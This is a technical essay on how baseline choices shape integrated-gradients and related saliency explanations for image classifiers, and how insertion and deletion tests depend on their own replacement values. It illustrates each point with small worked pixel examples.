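Xu and colleagues require $\alpha_{\max}$ to be large enough that the most blurred copy is "information-less". This is the usual requirement for a baseline, and the user still has to decide when an image meets it.

Even unlimited blur doesn't settle what the start looks like. The sum in the formula for $L$ extends infinitely far in every direction, while a photograph ends at its border, and Xu and colleagues don't specify what lies beyond it. For the image 9, 7, 3, 5, three common ways of handling the border lead to three starts:

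| Beyond the border | Start with unlimited blur |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and average only the pixels inside | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Repeat the edge pixels | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Fill it with zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first row is the uniform mean colour that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives as the limit of the method. In a photograph, repeating the edge pixels would lead to the average of the four corners. Filling with zeros leads to the all-zero baseline. It also adds a pattern during the blurring, because a uniformly white picture in a 0-to-1 encoding darkens at the edges first and looks like a white glow on black.

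If the maximum blur is limited, Blur IG starts from a blurred image, which is a blur baseline. Kim and colleagues ran Blur IG with a maximum blur width of 35 pixels. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a common input size, this blur leaves about 62% of the contrast in a pattern that goes from bright to dark and back once across the picture. Reducing the contrast to 1% requires a blur width of about 108 pixels.

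Xu and colleagues argue that the start matters less here than in ordinary IG because their technique "subsumes the baseline". The start comes from the image itself, through the same process that destroys its features, so the user doesn't have to choose an unrelated picture. The formula partly supports this argument. Increasing $\alpha_{\max}$ in Blur IG only adds a stretch at the blurred end of the path, whereas changing the baseline in ordinary IG changes every blend on the path. In the four-pixel example, a path that starts at 8, 8, 4, 4 gives 7.5 and −8.5, and starting at 6, 6, 6, 6 instead adds 14 to each. Once further blurring no longer affects the output, the attributions from any additional stretch add up to zero.

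This argument fails if the model responds to overall colour. If the border treatment made the same picture fade evenly from 6 to 0, the extra stretch would add another 18 to both pixels, raising the results from 21.5 and 5.5 to 39.5 and 23.5.

For a linear model, such as the contrast model, each pixel's attribution depends only on its starting and ending values, so Blur IG gives the same map as ordinary IG from the same starting image.

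Gradual blurring does help with nonlinear models in one respect, because a pixel with the baseline's colour can get a nonzero attribution. Take the image 10, 6, 2, 6, again with the model that multiplies the first two pixels. Pixel 2 already has the mean value of 6, so ordinary IG from the mean gives it zero. On the gradual path, it rises to 8 and returns to 6, and its attribution is −4. It is hard to say whether −4 is better than 0, since it comes entirely from that rise and return.

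Blur IG still favours some features over others. For a photograph of a baboon, Xu and colleagues show that IG from a grey-scale copy highlights the pink face and bottom, IG from a black image highlights the light parts, and Blur IG highlights the outline of the head and limbs, which they describe as a bias towards shape. *IG2* (2024) criticises the blurred starting image because it depends only on the image being explained, and so contains no information about the alternatives that the model or the data allow.

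Google Cloud's *Class BlurBaselineConfig (1.22.1)* describes a setting that is motivated by Blur IG but uses a fixed baseline, following a straight line from the most blurred image to the input. If the user doesn't set the width of the blur, the baseline is zero.

### Adding the largest components first

Changing the path can also help with an ordinary baseline. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) traces part of the speckle in IG maps to the straight-line path. In one example, the output hardly changes over the last 70% of the path, but the gradients remain large and leave attribution on irrelevant pixels. To address this, Spectral Integrated Gradients (Kim et al.) adds the image's dominant structure first and the rest later.

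The method splits the difference between image and baseline by singular value decomposition, which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple tables:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each component is a column pattern $u_i$ multiplied by a row pattern $v_i$, and the singular value $\lambda_i$ is its size. The sum of the first $k$ components is the closest approximation, by squared error, that uses only $k$ of them. The software does this for each colour channel separately.

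Adding whole components abruptly would make the path jump, so each one grows from nothing to full size over a stretch of length $\omega$, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.4. If $t$ is the progress along the path from 0 to 1, component $i$ starts to grow at

$$t_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}\right)$$

The largest component therefore starts growing immediately, and the smallest ones start last. At $\omega = 1$, they all grow together, as in ordinary IG.

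A picture of two by two pixels with a black baseline of zeros has two components:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their sizes are 8 and 2. The first grows from $t = 0$ to $t = 0.4$ and turns the black picture into one where every pixel is 4. The second starts at $0.6 \times (1 - 2/8) = 0.45$ and is complete at 0.85. At $t = 0.65$ it has reached half its size, and the pixels in the top row are 4.5 and 3.5. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the gradient by the change in the pixels and adds the result to the map.

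In this picture the larger component is also the coarser one, but this is not always true. One-pixel vertical stripes form a single component, so the path adds them all at once. A diagonal line on black splits into components of equal size, and the path adds them all at the same time, as a fade does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the link between size and coarseness is empirical and holds for natural photographs. When they tried the method on text, strict ordering lowered the score in three of four settings.

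Kim and colleagues tested the singular value decomposition path on photographs of pets and flowers and on ImageNet, with three classifiers for each. On the score that combines adding and removing pixels, it beat Blur IG in seven of the nine settings. A path built from a Laplacian pyramid, with the same gradual growth of the layers, averaged 0.351, against 0.405 for the singular value decomposition and, going by their main results, about 0.29 for ordinary IG. A version built from cosine waves scored only 0.273, so going from coarse to fine is not enough by itself. The score also depends on the overlap $\omega$. For pets and ResNet-18, raising $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the score from 0.518 to 0.363. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path becomes too similar to a straight line, but ordinary IG, which follows a straight line, scored 0.379, so this can't be the whole explanation.

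The method can't do without a baseline, because the table it splits is the difference $x - x'$. A different baseline gives different components. With a model that multiplies the two pixels in the top row, the same picture gets the following attributions:

| Baseline | Components, largest first | Top left | Top right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | +4 everywhere, then the checkerboard | 11.5 | 3.5 | 15 |
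| 4 everywhere | the checkerboard | 3.5 | −4.5 | −1 |
| 10 everywhere | −6 everywhere, then the checkerboard | −38.5 | −46.5 | −85 |

The checkerboard contributes 3.5 and −4.5 every time, and the rest comes from the baseline's colour. Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline among the method's limitations, although the method's scores changed less than ordinary IG's when they tried other baselines. They describe their own baseline both as a black image and as a tensor of zeros, which are the same only if the classifier standardises the colours after it receives the baseline.

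## Background colour as a few keypoint features

The baselines described so far are lists of pixel values, because pixels are the features they replace. An explanation can also use other features, such as the square patches and superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) listed in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). But these are still pieces of the picture, so removing one means painting it some other colour.

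An alternative is to describe the image as one background colour plus a few keypoint features, and to explain the model's output in terms of these. A keypoint feature has a position, a size and a contrast, which is how much brighter or darker it is than the background. There seems to be no published test of this proposal, so arguments about it rely mostly on small examples, along with experiments on related methods.

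### Contrast instead of colour

Write $b$ for the background colour and $c_k$ for the contrast of feature $k$. The renderer, which is the function that turns the features back into pixels, could compute the value of pixel $p$ as

$$x(p) = b + \sum_k c_k\, s_k(p)$$

where $s_k(p)$ is 1 inside feature $k$ and 0 outside it. The feature's position and size determine which pixels are inside.

The usual example picture has a background of 0.8 and an object of 0.2, so $b = 0.8$ and $c = -0.6$. Its numbers depend on the input encoding:

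| Input encoding | Background $b$ | Object | Contrast $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 0 to 1, inverted | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A pixel value of zero is black, mid-grey or white, depending on the encoding. The scale or sign of the contrast can also change, but zero contrast always means that the object is the same colour as the background and so is invisible. Zero contrast is therefore a natural reference for "nothing here" in all four encodings.

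### The reference colour that remains

The background colour has no such natural zero, so to run integrated gradients (IG) on the two features, the user still has to choose a reference background $b'$ to go with the reference contrast of 0. How much this choice matters depends on the model. The table gives the shares of the background colour and the contrast, in that order, for three models.

| Model output | $b' = 0$ | $b' = 1$ | $b$ held fixed at 0.8 |
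|---|---|---|---|
| $-c = 0.6$ | 0 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| $b = 0.8$ | 0.8 and 0 | −0.2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| $-bc = 0.48$ | 0.24 and 0.24 | −0.06 and 0.54 | 0 and 0.48 |

The model with output $-c$ is the contrast model from the pixel example. Here the object gets the whole 0.6 for any $b'$, whereas in pixels its share ranged from −0.2 with a black baseline to 0.8 with a white one. The model with output $b$ depends only on the background, whose attribution is $b - b'$, so the attribution again depends on the choice of baseline.

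The model with output $-bc$ responds more strongly to a dark object when the background is bright. Along the path, the background moves from $b'$ to 0.8 while the contrast grows from 0 to −0.6. The contrast's attribution is 0.6 times the average background on the way:

$$0.6 \times \frac{0.8 + b'}{2}$$

This gives 0.24 for black and 0.54 for white. The output is zero at every reference with no contrast, so a near-zero score doesn't help to choose between them. As with pixels, the choice also depends on the encoding. If $b'$ stays at 0 when the encoding changes from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the contrast's share of the same output rises from 0.24 to 0.54.

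With the keypoint description, an object no longer loses credit because it has the reference colour. The black parts of a killer whale disappear from an IG map with a black baseline, but they have a clear contrast with a grey sea whatever $b'$ is. A less useful gain is that the keypoint description needs only one colour, while a pixel baseline needs a replacement for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Most people who choose a pixel baseline already pick one colour and repeat it.

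The choice of baseline colour $b'$ has no effect on the explanation only if the model ignores the background colour $b$ or the user holds $b$ fixed. If the output is a sum of one part that depends on $b$ and another that depends on the contrasts, $b'$ affects only the credit given to the background. Holding $b$ fixed is the same as the method of fixing the coarse layers, with the background colour as the only fixed layer, so the colour gets no credit.

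### Which part is the background

This description also requires choosing which region is the background. The example picture could equally be described as a canvas of 0.2 with a large surrounding feature of contrast +0.6. The model and the pixels are the same, but the surroundings now get the whole 0.6 and the dark region gets nothing. The pixel version gave the same two results, one with the background's colour as the baseline and the other with the object's.

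The 0.6 for the object is therefore partly a convention, because contrast is a relation between two regions and the keypoint description assigns it to whichever one is treated as the feature. Most people would agree that the sky is the background in a picture of a small bird in a clear sky. But for a close-up of a face, or a beach with equal areas of sand and sea, the software would need a rule for choosing the background, and a different rule could reverse the explanation.

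Position has no natural zero. In most software, the coordinate (0, 0) is a corner of the picture, so a path from there would slide the object in from the corner. It makes more sense to hold the position fixed and change only the contrast. A feature disappears at either zero size or zero contrast, so the user has to choose between shrinking and fading it. Suppose the output is the total darkness of a square object, $-c$ times the side length squared, with $c = -0.6$ and a side of 1. If both contrast and size start from zero, IG attributes 0.2 to the contrast and 0.4 to the size. If the size stays fixed, IG attributes all 0.6 to the contrast.

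A few keypoints also can't capture all the detail in a real photograph. An explanation that omits the remaining detail describes the classifier's response to a simplified drawing, which may differ from its response to the photograph. Adding the detail back as a fixed layer makes the picture exact, but then removing a keypoint for a dog's body leaves the fur texture behind, and the classifier may still recognise the dog.

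### Deleting keypoints

Some renderers store the colour of each keypoint instead of its contrast and fill the space between the points. A simple one gives each pixel the weighted average

$$x(p) = \frac{\sum_k w_k(p)\, v_k}{\sum_k w_k(p)}$$

where $v_k$ is the colour of keypoint $k$ and the weight $w_k(p)$ falls with the distance from that keypoint. Deleting a keypoint then leaves no hole, because the remaining ones supply the colour. If someone deletes the keypoint on the object in the example, the background's 0.8 spreads over its place.

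This spares the user from choosing a colour, but the 0.8 is still a baseline. It comes from the explained image, so a photograph with a different background would give a different value. A more capable renderer makes the results harder to interpret, which is why Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, decided against using a generative network to fill gaps. If the network always paints a car next to a traffic light, deleting the car changes nothing, and nobody can tell whether the car was unimportant or the network put it back.

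When no keypoints are left, the formula divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to supply a default colour. A common fix is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, which sets every pixel of the empty picture to zero, whatever colour that represents.

Unlike many explanations, Shapley values require the empty picture. A Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. Suppose a model returns the brightness at the object's location, and the background's keypoints form one feature and the object's keypoints another. For simplicity, each pixel takes the colour of the nearest remaining keypoint. The output is then 0.2 with both features or with the object alone, 0.8 with the background alone, and the default colour $d$ with neither.

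| Order of adding | Effect of the background | Effect of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Background, then object | $0.8 - d$ | −0.6 |
| Object, then background | 0 | $0.2 - d$ |
| Average with $d = 0$ | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average with $d = 1$ | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Changing the default from black to white lowers both values by 0.5. In general, if the change raises the output for the empty picture by $d$, each of $n$ features loses $d/n$. With fifty keypoints, the effect on each would be small, but their total would still fall by $d$.

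### Keypoint models with a separate background

He, Wandt and Rhodin (2021), in *LatentKeypointGAN*, built an image generator that separates keypoints from the background much as the proposal does. It is a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. It starts from random numbers and produces a fixed number of keypoint positions, a list of numbers for each keypoint's appearance, and another list for the background. The influence of keypoint $j$, at position $k^j$, on pixel $p$ is

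$$H^j(p) = \exp\left(-\lVert p - k^j\rVert^2 / \tau\right)$$

where $\tau$ sets the range. The background's influence is 1 minus the strongest keypoint influence at that pixel. At a distance of $\sqrt{\tau}$ from a lone keypoint, the keypoint's influence is about 0.37 and the background's is 0.63. During training, a penalty discourages changes around the keypoints when only the background's numbers change.

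With no keypoints at all, the background's influence would be 1 everywhere, and the generator would produce the whole picture from the background's numbers. No setting of those numbers represents "no background". Even all zeros would produce some picture, because the generator builds every image from a small grid of numbers that it learned in training. The default therefore ends up in the network's weights, where users can't easily see it.

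He and colleagues use the generator to make and edit pictures of faces, people and bedrooms, not to explain classifiers. To explain a classifier with it, someone would first have to find the keypoints and appearance numbers that reproduce a given photograph.

Older keypoint detectors measure something close to contrast. The best-known, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), subtracts blurred copies of an image from each other and looks for points lighter or darker than everything around them. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't affect the result, as with the fine scale layers. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes each keypoint as having a location, a size, an orientation and a response strength. It uses keypoints to decide how to alter images when testing a classifier, not to divide credit for an output.

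*Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to an explanation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, with attention weights setting how much each patch takes from every other. Wu and colleagues counted the SIFT keypoints in each patch and found that patches with keypoints gave much of their attention to other patches with keypoints. They did not measure how much any keypoint contributed to the output. SIFT also converts the image to greyscale first, so a red berry on equally bright green leaves might have no keypoint.

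*Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery* (2019) sorted SIFT keypoints into 3 to 20 groups and described each image by how many of its keypoints fell in each group. It concluded that such descriptions "do not provide interpretable explanations". This is at most weak evidence against the proposal, because counting the keypoints discards their positions, so no renderer could draw the picture from the counts.

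### Masks on wavelet and shearlet coefficients

Of the features for which researchers have built and tested explanation methods, wavelet coefficients are the closest to keypoints. Each coefficient measures detail of one size and direction at one place. The coefficients and a coarse copy of the image together reproduce the original image exactly, but they take about as many numbers as the original.

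CartoonX, the method of Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, looks for a small set of coefficients that is enough to preserve the classifier's output. If $h$ is the list of coefficients and $s$ is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, the classifier receives

$$f\big(s \odot h + (1 - s) \odot v\big)$$

where $f$ turns coefficients back into pixels, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $v$ supplies the replacements. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) gives the same formula. The search starts by keeping everything. Over 2,000 steps, it then minimises the change in output plus a penalty on the size of the mask.

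The replacements in $v$ are a baseline. CartoonX draws them from random noise with the same mean and spread as the image's coefficients at each scale. For fine detail, the mean is close to zero. For the coarse copy, it is the picture's average brightness, so removing everything leaves noise around that brightness rather than black. In effect, CartoonX holds the overall brightness fixed. In the four-pixel image 9, 7, 3, 5, for example, the mean of 6 is the only number at its scale, so its replacement is also 6 and the method could never remove it.

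Kolek and colleagues also tried replacing coefficients with zero and, judging by eye from example pictures, found the explanations much less meaningful. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so zero in the coarse copy meant black, which may be part of the reason.

The final explanation is a greyscale picture with the removed coefficients set to zero. A black area can therefore mean either that the coarse copy didn't matter there or that the classifier needed a black object. Black pixels cause the same ambiguity with a black baseline.

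On 100 random ImageNet photographs, CartoonX preserved the classifier's output with a smaller fraction of features than methods that rank pixels. Part of this advantage may come from wavelets themselves, since a few large coefficients can give a recognisable picture. Kolek and colleagues checked that randomly chosen coefficients did no better than randomly chosen pixels. A stricter check would be to keep the largest coefficients, as image compression does, without using the classifier.

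*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) replaces wavelets with shearlets, whose long, tilted shapes fit edges better. Its method, ShearletX, uses 49 coefficients for every pixel position, so a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels needs a mask of about 3.2 million numbers, far more than a few keypoints would need. ShearletX also draws its replacements from noise matched to the image.

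ShearletX adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel values in the explanation, which removes blurry areas that aren't needed for the classification. This penalty again favours one colour, the one whose pixel value is zero. With pixel values from 0 to 1, keeping 100 pixels of a plain background adds 80 to the penalty if its brightness is 0.8 and 20 if it is 0.2, before the penalty is weighted. With values from −1 to 1, mid-grey would add nothing. Whether a plain background appears in the explanation can therefore depend on its colour as well as its importance. The paper's examples do keep the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog, but the paper also reports that colours can become distorted when they aren't needed for the classification.

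The ShearletX paper proves that masking shearlet coefficients can't create new edges in an idealised continuous image. Edges show up as coefficients that stay large at fine scales, and masking multiplies coefficients by numbers between 0 and 1, which can't make small ones large. The proof covers the displayed explanation, which has zeros in place of whatever the mask removed, but the search for the mask runs the classifier on images with added noise, which can contain new edges.

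In a comparison on 500 ImageNet photographs, Fong and colleagues' smooth pixel masks created almost no new edges and ShearletX created slightly more. Pixel masks without a smoothness requirement created far more. ShearletX kept more of the class probability for the amount of image information it retained than smooth masks or WaveletX, a wavelet version of the same method. It took 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for smooth masks, 8 for WaveletX and 0.3 for IG. The experiment supports the choice of features but provides little evidence about baselines, because it didn't vary the replacement values.

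### Integrated gradients on wavelet coefficients

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto et al., 2024) applies IG directly to wavelet coefficients. Its Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) follows the usual straight line from baseline coefficients to the image's coefficients, and turns each point on the line back into an image for the classifier. Completeness still holds, so the attributions are still relative to the classifier's output for a baseline image.

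Kasmi and colleagues describe the usual choice of zero as the complete absence of features. That is right for the detail coefficients, but setting the coarse coefficients to zero as well gives the all-zero image. Their page *Feature attribution in the Wavelet domain* explicitly starts from a baseline image, typically zero, and computes its coefficients.

The effect appears in the four-pixel image, whose coefficients are a mean of 6, steps of 2, and details of 1 and −1. The model again multiplies the first two pixels. Only the baseline for the mean changes between rows, while the steps and details always start from zero.

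| Baseline for the mean | Mean | Steps | Details | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 16 | −1 | 63 |
| 6, held fixed | 0 | 28 | −1 | 27 |
| 10 | −72 | 36 | −1 | −37 |

The details' share stays at −1 because their effect on this output doesn't depend on the mean. The effect of the steps does depend on the mean, so their share more than doubles from the first row to the last, like the contrast's share in the model with output $-bc$.

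This is a problem for conclusions about which scale matters most. According to the page, WAM with IG shows that the coarse coefficients are relatively more important than the details. The first row of the table fits this, with 48 for the mean, but in the second row the mean is 0. Comparing different networks on the same images is safer. Kasmi and colleagues averaged 1,000 explanations for each of several classifiers and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than versions trained to resist adversarial changes. The baseline was the same for all the classifiers, and the result agrees with earlier research that used other methods.

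WAM also did well in insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove features in order of attribution and measure how the model's output changes. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, WAM with IG scored 0.447 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.049 for deletion, where lower is better. Ordinary IG scored 0.113 on both. For sounds, WAM did better on insertion (0.436 against 0.267) but worse on deletion (0.260 against 0.047).

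In one of the paper's checks, three families of wavelets gave the same image scores to eight decimal places. This is puzzling because Kasmi and colleagues show that different wavelets emphasise different structures. Such exact agreement would be very unlikely if the test ranked different features in each case.

(The paper also says that completeness requires a smooth wavelet and excludes the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet. This restriction seems unnecessary. Turning coefficients back into pixels only takes multiplication by constants and addition, so the gradients always exist for this step. The four-pixel example uses Haar wavelets, and its attributions add up correctly.)

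### Models that accept missing patches

Unlike most networks, a vision transformer doesn't need a complete image. It turns each patch, usually 16 by 16 pixels, into a token, which is a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can drop some without replacing them.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) tested this on ImageNet photographs by comparing a transformer with dropped tokens to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, with the same patches blacked out. With half of each image missing at random, the ResNet labelled many unrelated pictures "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", which suggests it responded to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was missing,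 the predictions had little to do with its content. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one.

The choice of replacement colour also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues used LIME, which switches off random sets of patches and fits a simple linear model to the outputs to estimate each patch's importance. They repeated it with eight replacement colours and measured how much the most important patches overlapped between each pair of colours. For the ResNet, the overlap was barely greater than between random explanations. For the transformer with dropped tokens, it was perfect, but only because the replacement colour never enters the calculation.

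Dropping tokens accounts for only part of the improvement, because a transformer with blacked-out patches already did much better than the ResNet. Training the ResNet on images with half their patches blacked out also removed much of the problem, but this produces a different model from the one the user wanted to explain. Blurring the patches reduced the ResNet's errors less, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise fully blurred images.

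Dropping tokens removes the need for a replacement colour, but it has limits that matter for the keypoint proposal. A token is either present or absent, so the method can't produce the gradual blends that IG requires. Jain and colleagues note that it also rules out using gradients to optimise a mask. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the shape of the gap is still available to the model. Removing exactly the patches that show a cat, for example, could leave a gap whose outline still suggests a cat.

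Background colour is also spread over many tokens. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches, and a plain wall might fill 150 of them. Dropping one changes the output little, even if the model depends on the wall's colour, because the other 149 still show it. To measure the colour's effect, the user has to drop all 150 together, which also removes any other information they contain.

If the user drops every patch, a standard vision transformer can still return a prediction, because it has an extra token that doesn't come from the image. Jain and colleagues don't examine this case. The prediction would be the same for every photograph because it would depend only on the network's weights. Explanations that start from the empty image, such as Shapley values, would be relative to this baseline prediction. The user would no longer have to choose a colour, but the baseline prediction could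 differ between networks, and a network that had never seen an empty image in training could return almost any prediction.

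## How baselines are tested, and why the tests need a baseline too

Most comparisons of saliency methods use insertion and deletion tests, which change the explained image and check whether the model's output responds as the saliency map predicts. Sarpong and Commey credit the versions for images to Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Sort the pixels from highest to lowest attribution.
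2. Replace the first few pixels with some other value and record the model's output for the class.
3. Replace the next few as well, record the output again, and continue until no original pixel is left.
4. Plot the recorded outputs and measure the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a low area under the curve is good, because the output should fall quickly if the pixels the model depends on are replaced first. The insertion test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the originals in the same order, so a high area is good. Neither test needs a person to mark the important parts of the picture. Both use only the order of the attributions, so two maps that rank the pixels the same way get the same score.

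The removed pixels have to be replaced with something, so the test has its own baseline. The experimenter must choose between black, grey, blur and other options, as the person who made the map did, and their choices can differ. Martino and Tschiatschek, for example, restored pixels to a blurred copy of the photograph.

### The test favours maps made with its own baseline

The contrast model shows how much the replacement matters. Its output is 0.6 for a background of 0.8 and an object of 0.2. If the background and the object are each treated as one feature, removing both leaves a uniform picture with an output of 0, so the deletion score depends only on the output after the first removal.

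| Replacement | Output without the background | Output without the object | Better to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | background |
| White, 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | object |
| Grey, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no difference |

Integrated gradients (IG) from a black baseline attributes 0.8 to the background and −0.2 to the object, so the test removes the background first. That is the best possible order if the test replaces pixels with black and the worst possible if it replaces them with white. The IG map from a white baseline gives the best order for white replacement and the worst for black.

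The same thing happens with any linear model. If the model is $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + a$ and the test replaces a set of pixels $S$ with the values $r_i$, the output becomes

$$F(x) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

Each term in the sum is the attribution that IG gives pixel $i$ with baseline $r$. If a pixel with a small term is removed just before one with a larger term, swapping the two lowers the output at the step between them and leaves all other steps unchanged. Removing the pixels with the largest attributions first therefore gives the smallest area under the deletion curve. At least for a linear model, no method can beat IG on a deletion test that uses the same baseline as IG.

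Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove for linear models that the best method depends on how the test replaces pixels. If the test sets pixels to zero, the best order ranks them by $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, IG from zero and occlusion with zero all produce this order, and so does RISE, which averages the model's output over randomly masked copies of the image. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the best order depends only on the weights $w_i$, and the best methods according to the paper are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. In each case, the same methods are also best on the insertion test.

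The paper's noise result has the order backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so in the contrast picture, adding it to the background (weight 1) raises the output from 0.6 to 1.1, and adding it to the object (weight −1) lowers the output to 0.1. The smallest weight should therefore go first, but the paper puts the largest first. The conclusion that the best order changes with the replacement still holds. The proof also adds noise to the pixels, whereas the paper's experiments replace the pixels with noise. For a linear model, replacing pixels with uniform noise again has the same average effect as replacing them with mid-grey, so that test would favour IG from mid-grey.

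Tests that use the size of the attributions have the same dependence. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a standard measure, subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the resulting drop in output with the drop that the attributions $\phi$ predict:

$$\mathbb{E}_I \left[ \big( I^\top \phi - (F(x) - F(x - I)) \big)^2 \right]$$

Low values are good, and the best attribution $\phi$ depends on which changes the experimenter draws. For example, the one-pixel model $F(x) = x^2$ outputs 0.25 at brightness 0.5. If every change turns the pixel black, the output drops by 0.25 for a change of 0.5, so the perfect attribution is 0.5. If every change turns it white, the output rises by 0.75 for a change of the same size, so the perfect attribution is 1.5.

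### Eleven replacements and 14,000 explanations

Picard and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters for a trained network. They explained the predictions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with more than a dozen methods and scored about 14,000 explanations, using 11 replacements:

- five colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median and the image's own mean;
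- two kinds of noise, uniform and normal;
- two ways of shuffling pixels, across the whole image or within a small area;
- two ways of scrambling the image's frequencies, by their strength or by their position.

The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the replacement. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could choose the replacement to make a particular method look good. The insertion test gave much more consistent rankings. The researchers repeated the experiment on a vision transformer with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. Deletion was again unreliable, and insertion depended on the replacement more than it had for the ResNet.

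Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and the paper gives a reason to distrust those from insertion. At each step of both tests, the team measured the distance between the network's internal activations for the altered image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data by this measure. Most of the deletion score comes from early steps, when the photograph is still largely intact. Picard and colleagues conclude that a map scores well on insertion mainly by making the image resemble the training data in as few steps as possible. This could be why the choice of replacement has little effect on the ranking.

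### Removing information without leaving the training data

In their view, a good replacement should remove the information in the pixels it covers and keep the altered image close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores (the logits) fell as the replacement covered more of the image. None of the existing replacements did both well, and those that removed more information produced images less like the training data.

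When the team ran a ResNet-50 on images consisting only of a baseline, the network predicted a class with high confidence for most of the eight baselines they tried. A grey square that looks empty to a person may therefore count as evidence for some class.

Filling the gap with a generative model keeps the image realistic but, as with the car and the traffic light, may put the removed information back. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes the snow first, and the generative model fills the space with more snow. The classifier's output barely falls, and the correct map gets a bad score. In another example, they removed scattered pixels following one map and connected areas following another. The generative model rebuilt an image with the same content both times,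 and both maps got the same deletion score.

### A baseline built from the model

The team concludes from these failures that the replacement should depend on the model but not on the image being explained. They propose searching for an image that makes every activation just before the network's last layer zero, so that the logits come only from that layer's bias terms.

Left free to change any pixel, the search would probably end in speckle. It therefore describes the image as a sum of waves, gives each wave the average strength it has in the dataset, and changes only the waves' positions:

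$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_\varphi \left\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $r$ holds the fixed strengths of the waves, $\varphi$ holds their positions, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves into pixels, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer. The team made such images for nine ImageNet models, and the images looked very different from one another. In the paper's measurements, the new baseline removed more information than the existing ones while staying closer to the training data.

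This improvement is partly built into the measurements. The logits are calculated directly from the activations that the search pushes towards zero, and the distance to the training data appears to use the same activations. The paper argues that an image with zero activations is no farther from the data than the training image with the smallest activations. That is true, but even the smallest activations could be large. The paper also argues that the image must be familiar to the network because it comes from the network's weights. This argument is weaker, since people also use a network's weights to make images that fool it.

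The zero activations also apply only to the complete baseline image. Halfway through a deletion test, the network receives a photograph with patches of an artificial texture, and the search doesn't ensure that this mixture is neutral. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image, and they don't show that rankings made with the new baseline are closer to the truth. For a linear model, the test would still favour IG, now with the generated image as its baseline. The proposal is still an improvement because it replaces human intuition about emptiness with a condition anyone can check on the model.

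### The best baseline differs between methods

DiffID, the main score in the Spectral Integrated Gradients paper by Kim and colleagues, is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. They expect the subtraction to cancel the effects of running the model on unusual images. In their main ImageNet results for ResNet-18, ordinary IG scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159.

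Subtraction cancels anything that shifts both curves equally, but it can't cancel a bias toward one order of pixels. In the contrast example, removing or restoring the background first gives middle values of −0.2 for deletion and 0.8 for insertion if the replacement is black, a difference of 1. With a white replacement, the two values swap, so the difference is −1. Picard and colleagues tested the same subtraction on real networks, under the name symmetric relevance gain, with 10 replacements and 12 methods. They found that the rankings still depended on the replacement. An earlier study found the score more stable, but they note that it didn't include replacements that remove a lot of information.

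Kim and colleagues also measured DiffID for explanations made with three baselines, using 500 ImageNet photographs and ResNet-18. The methods they tested included Guided IG, which first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients.

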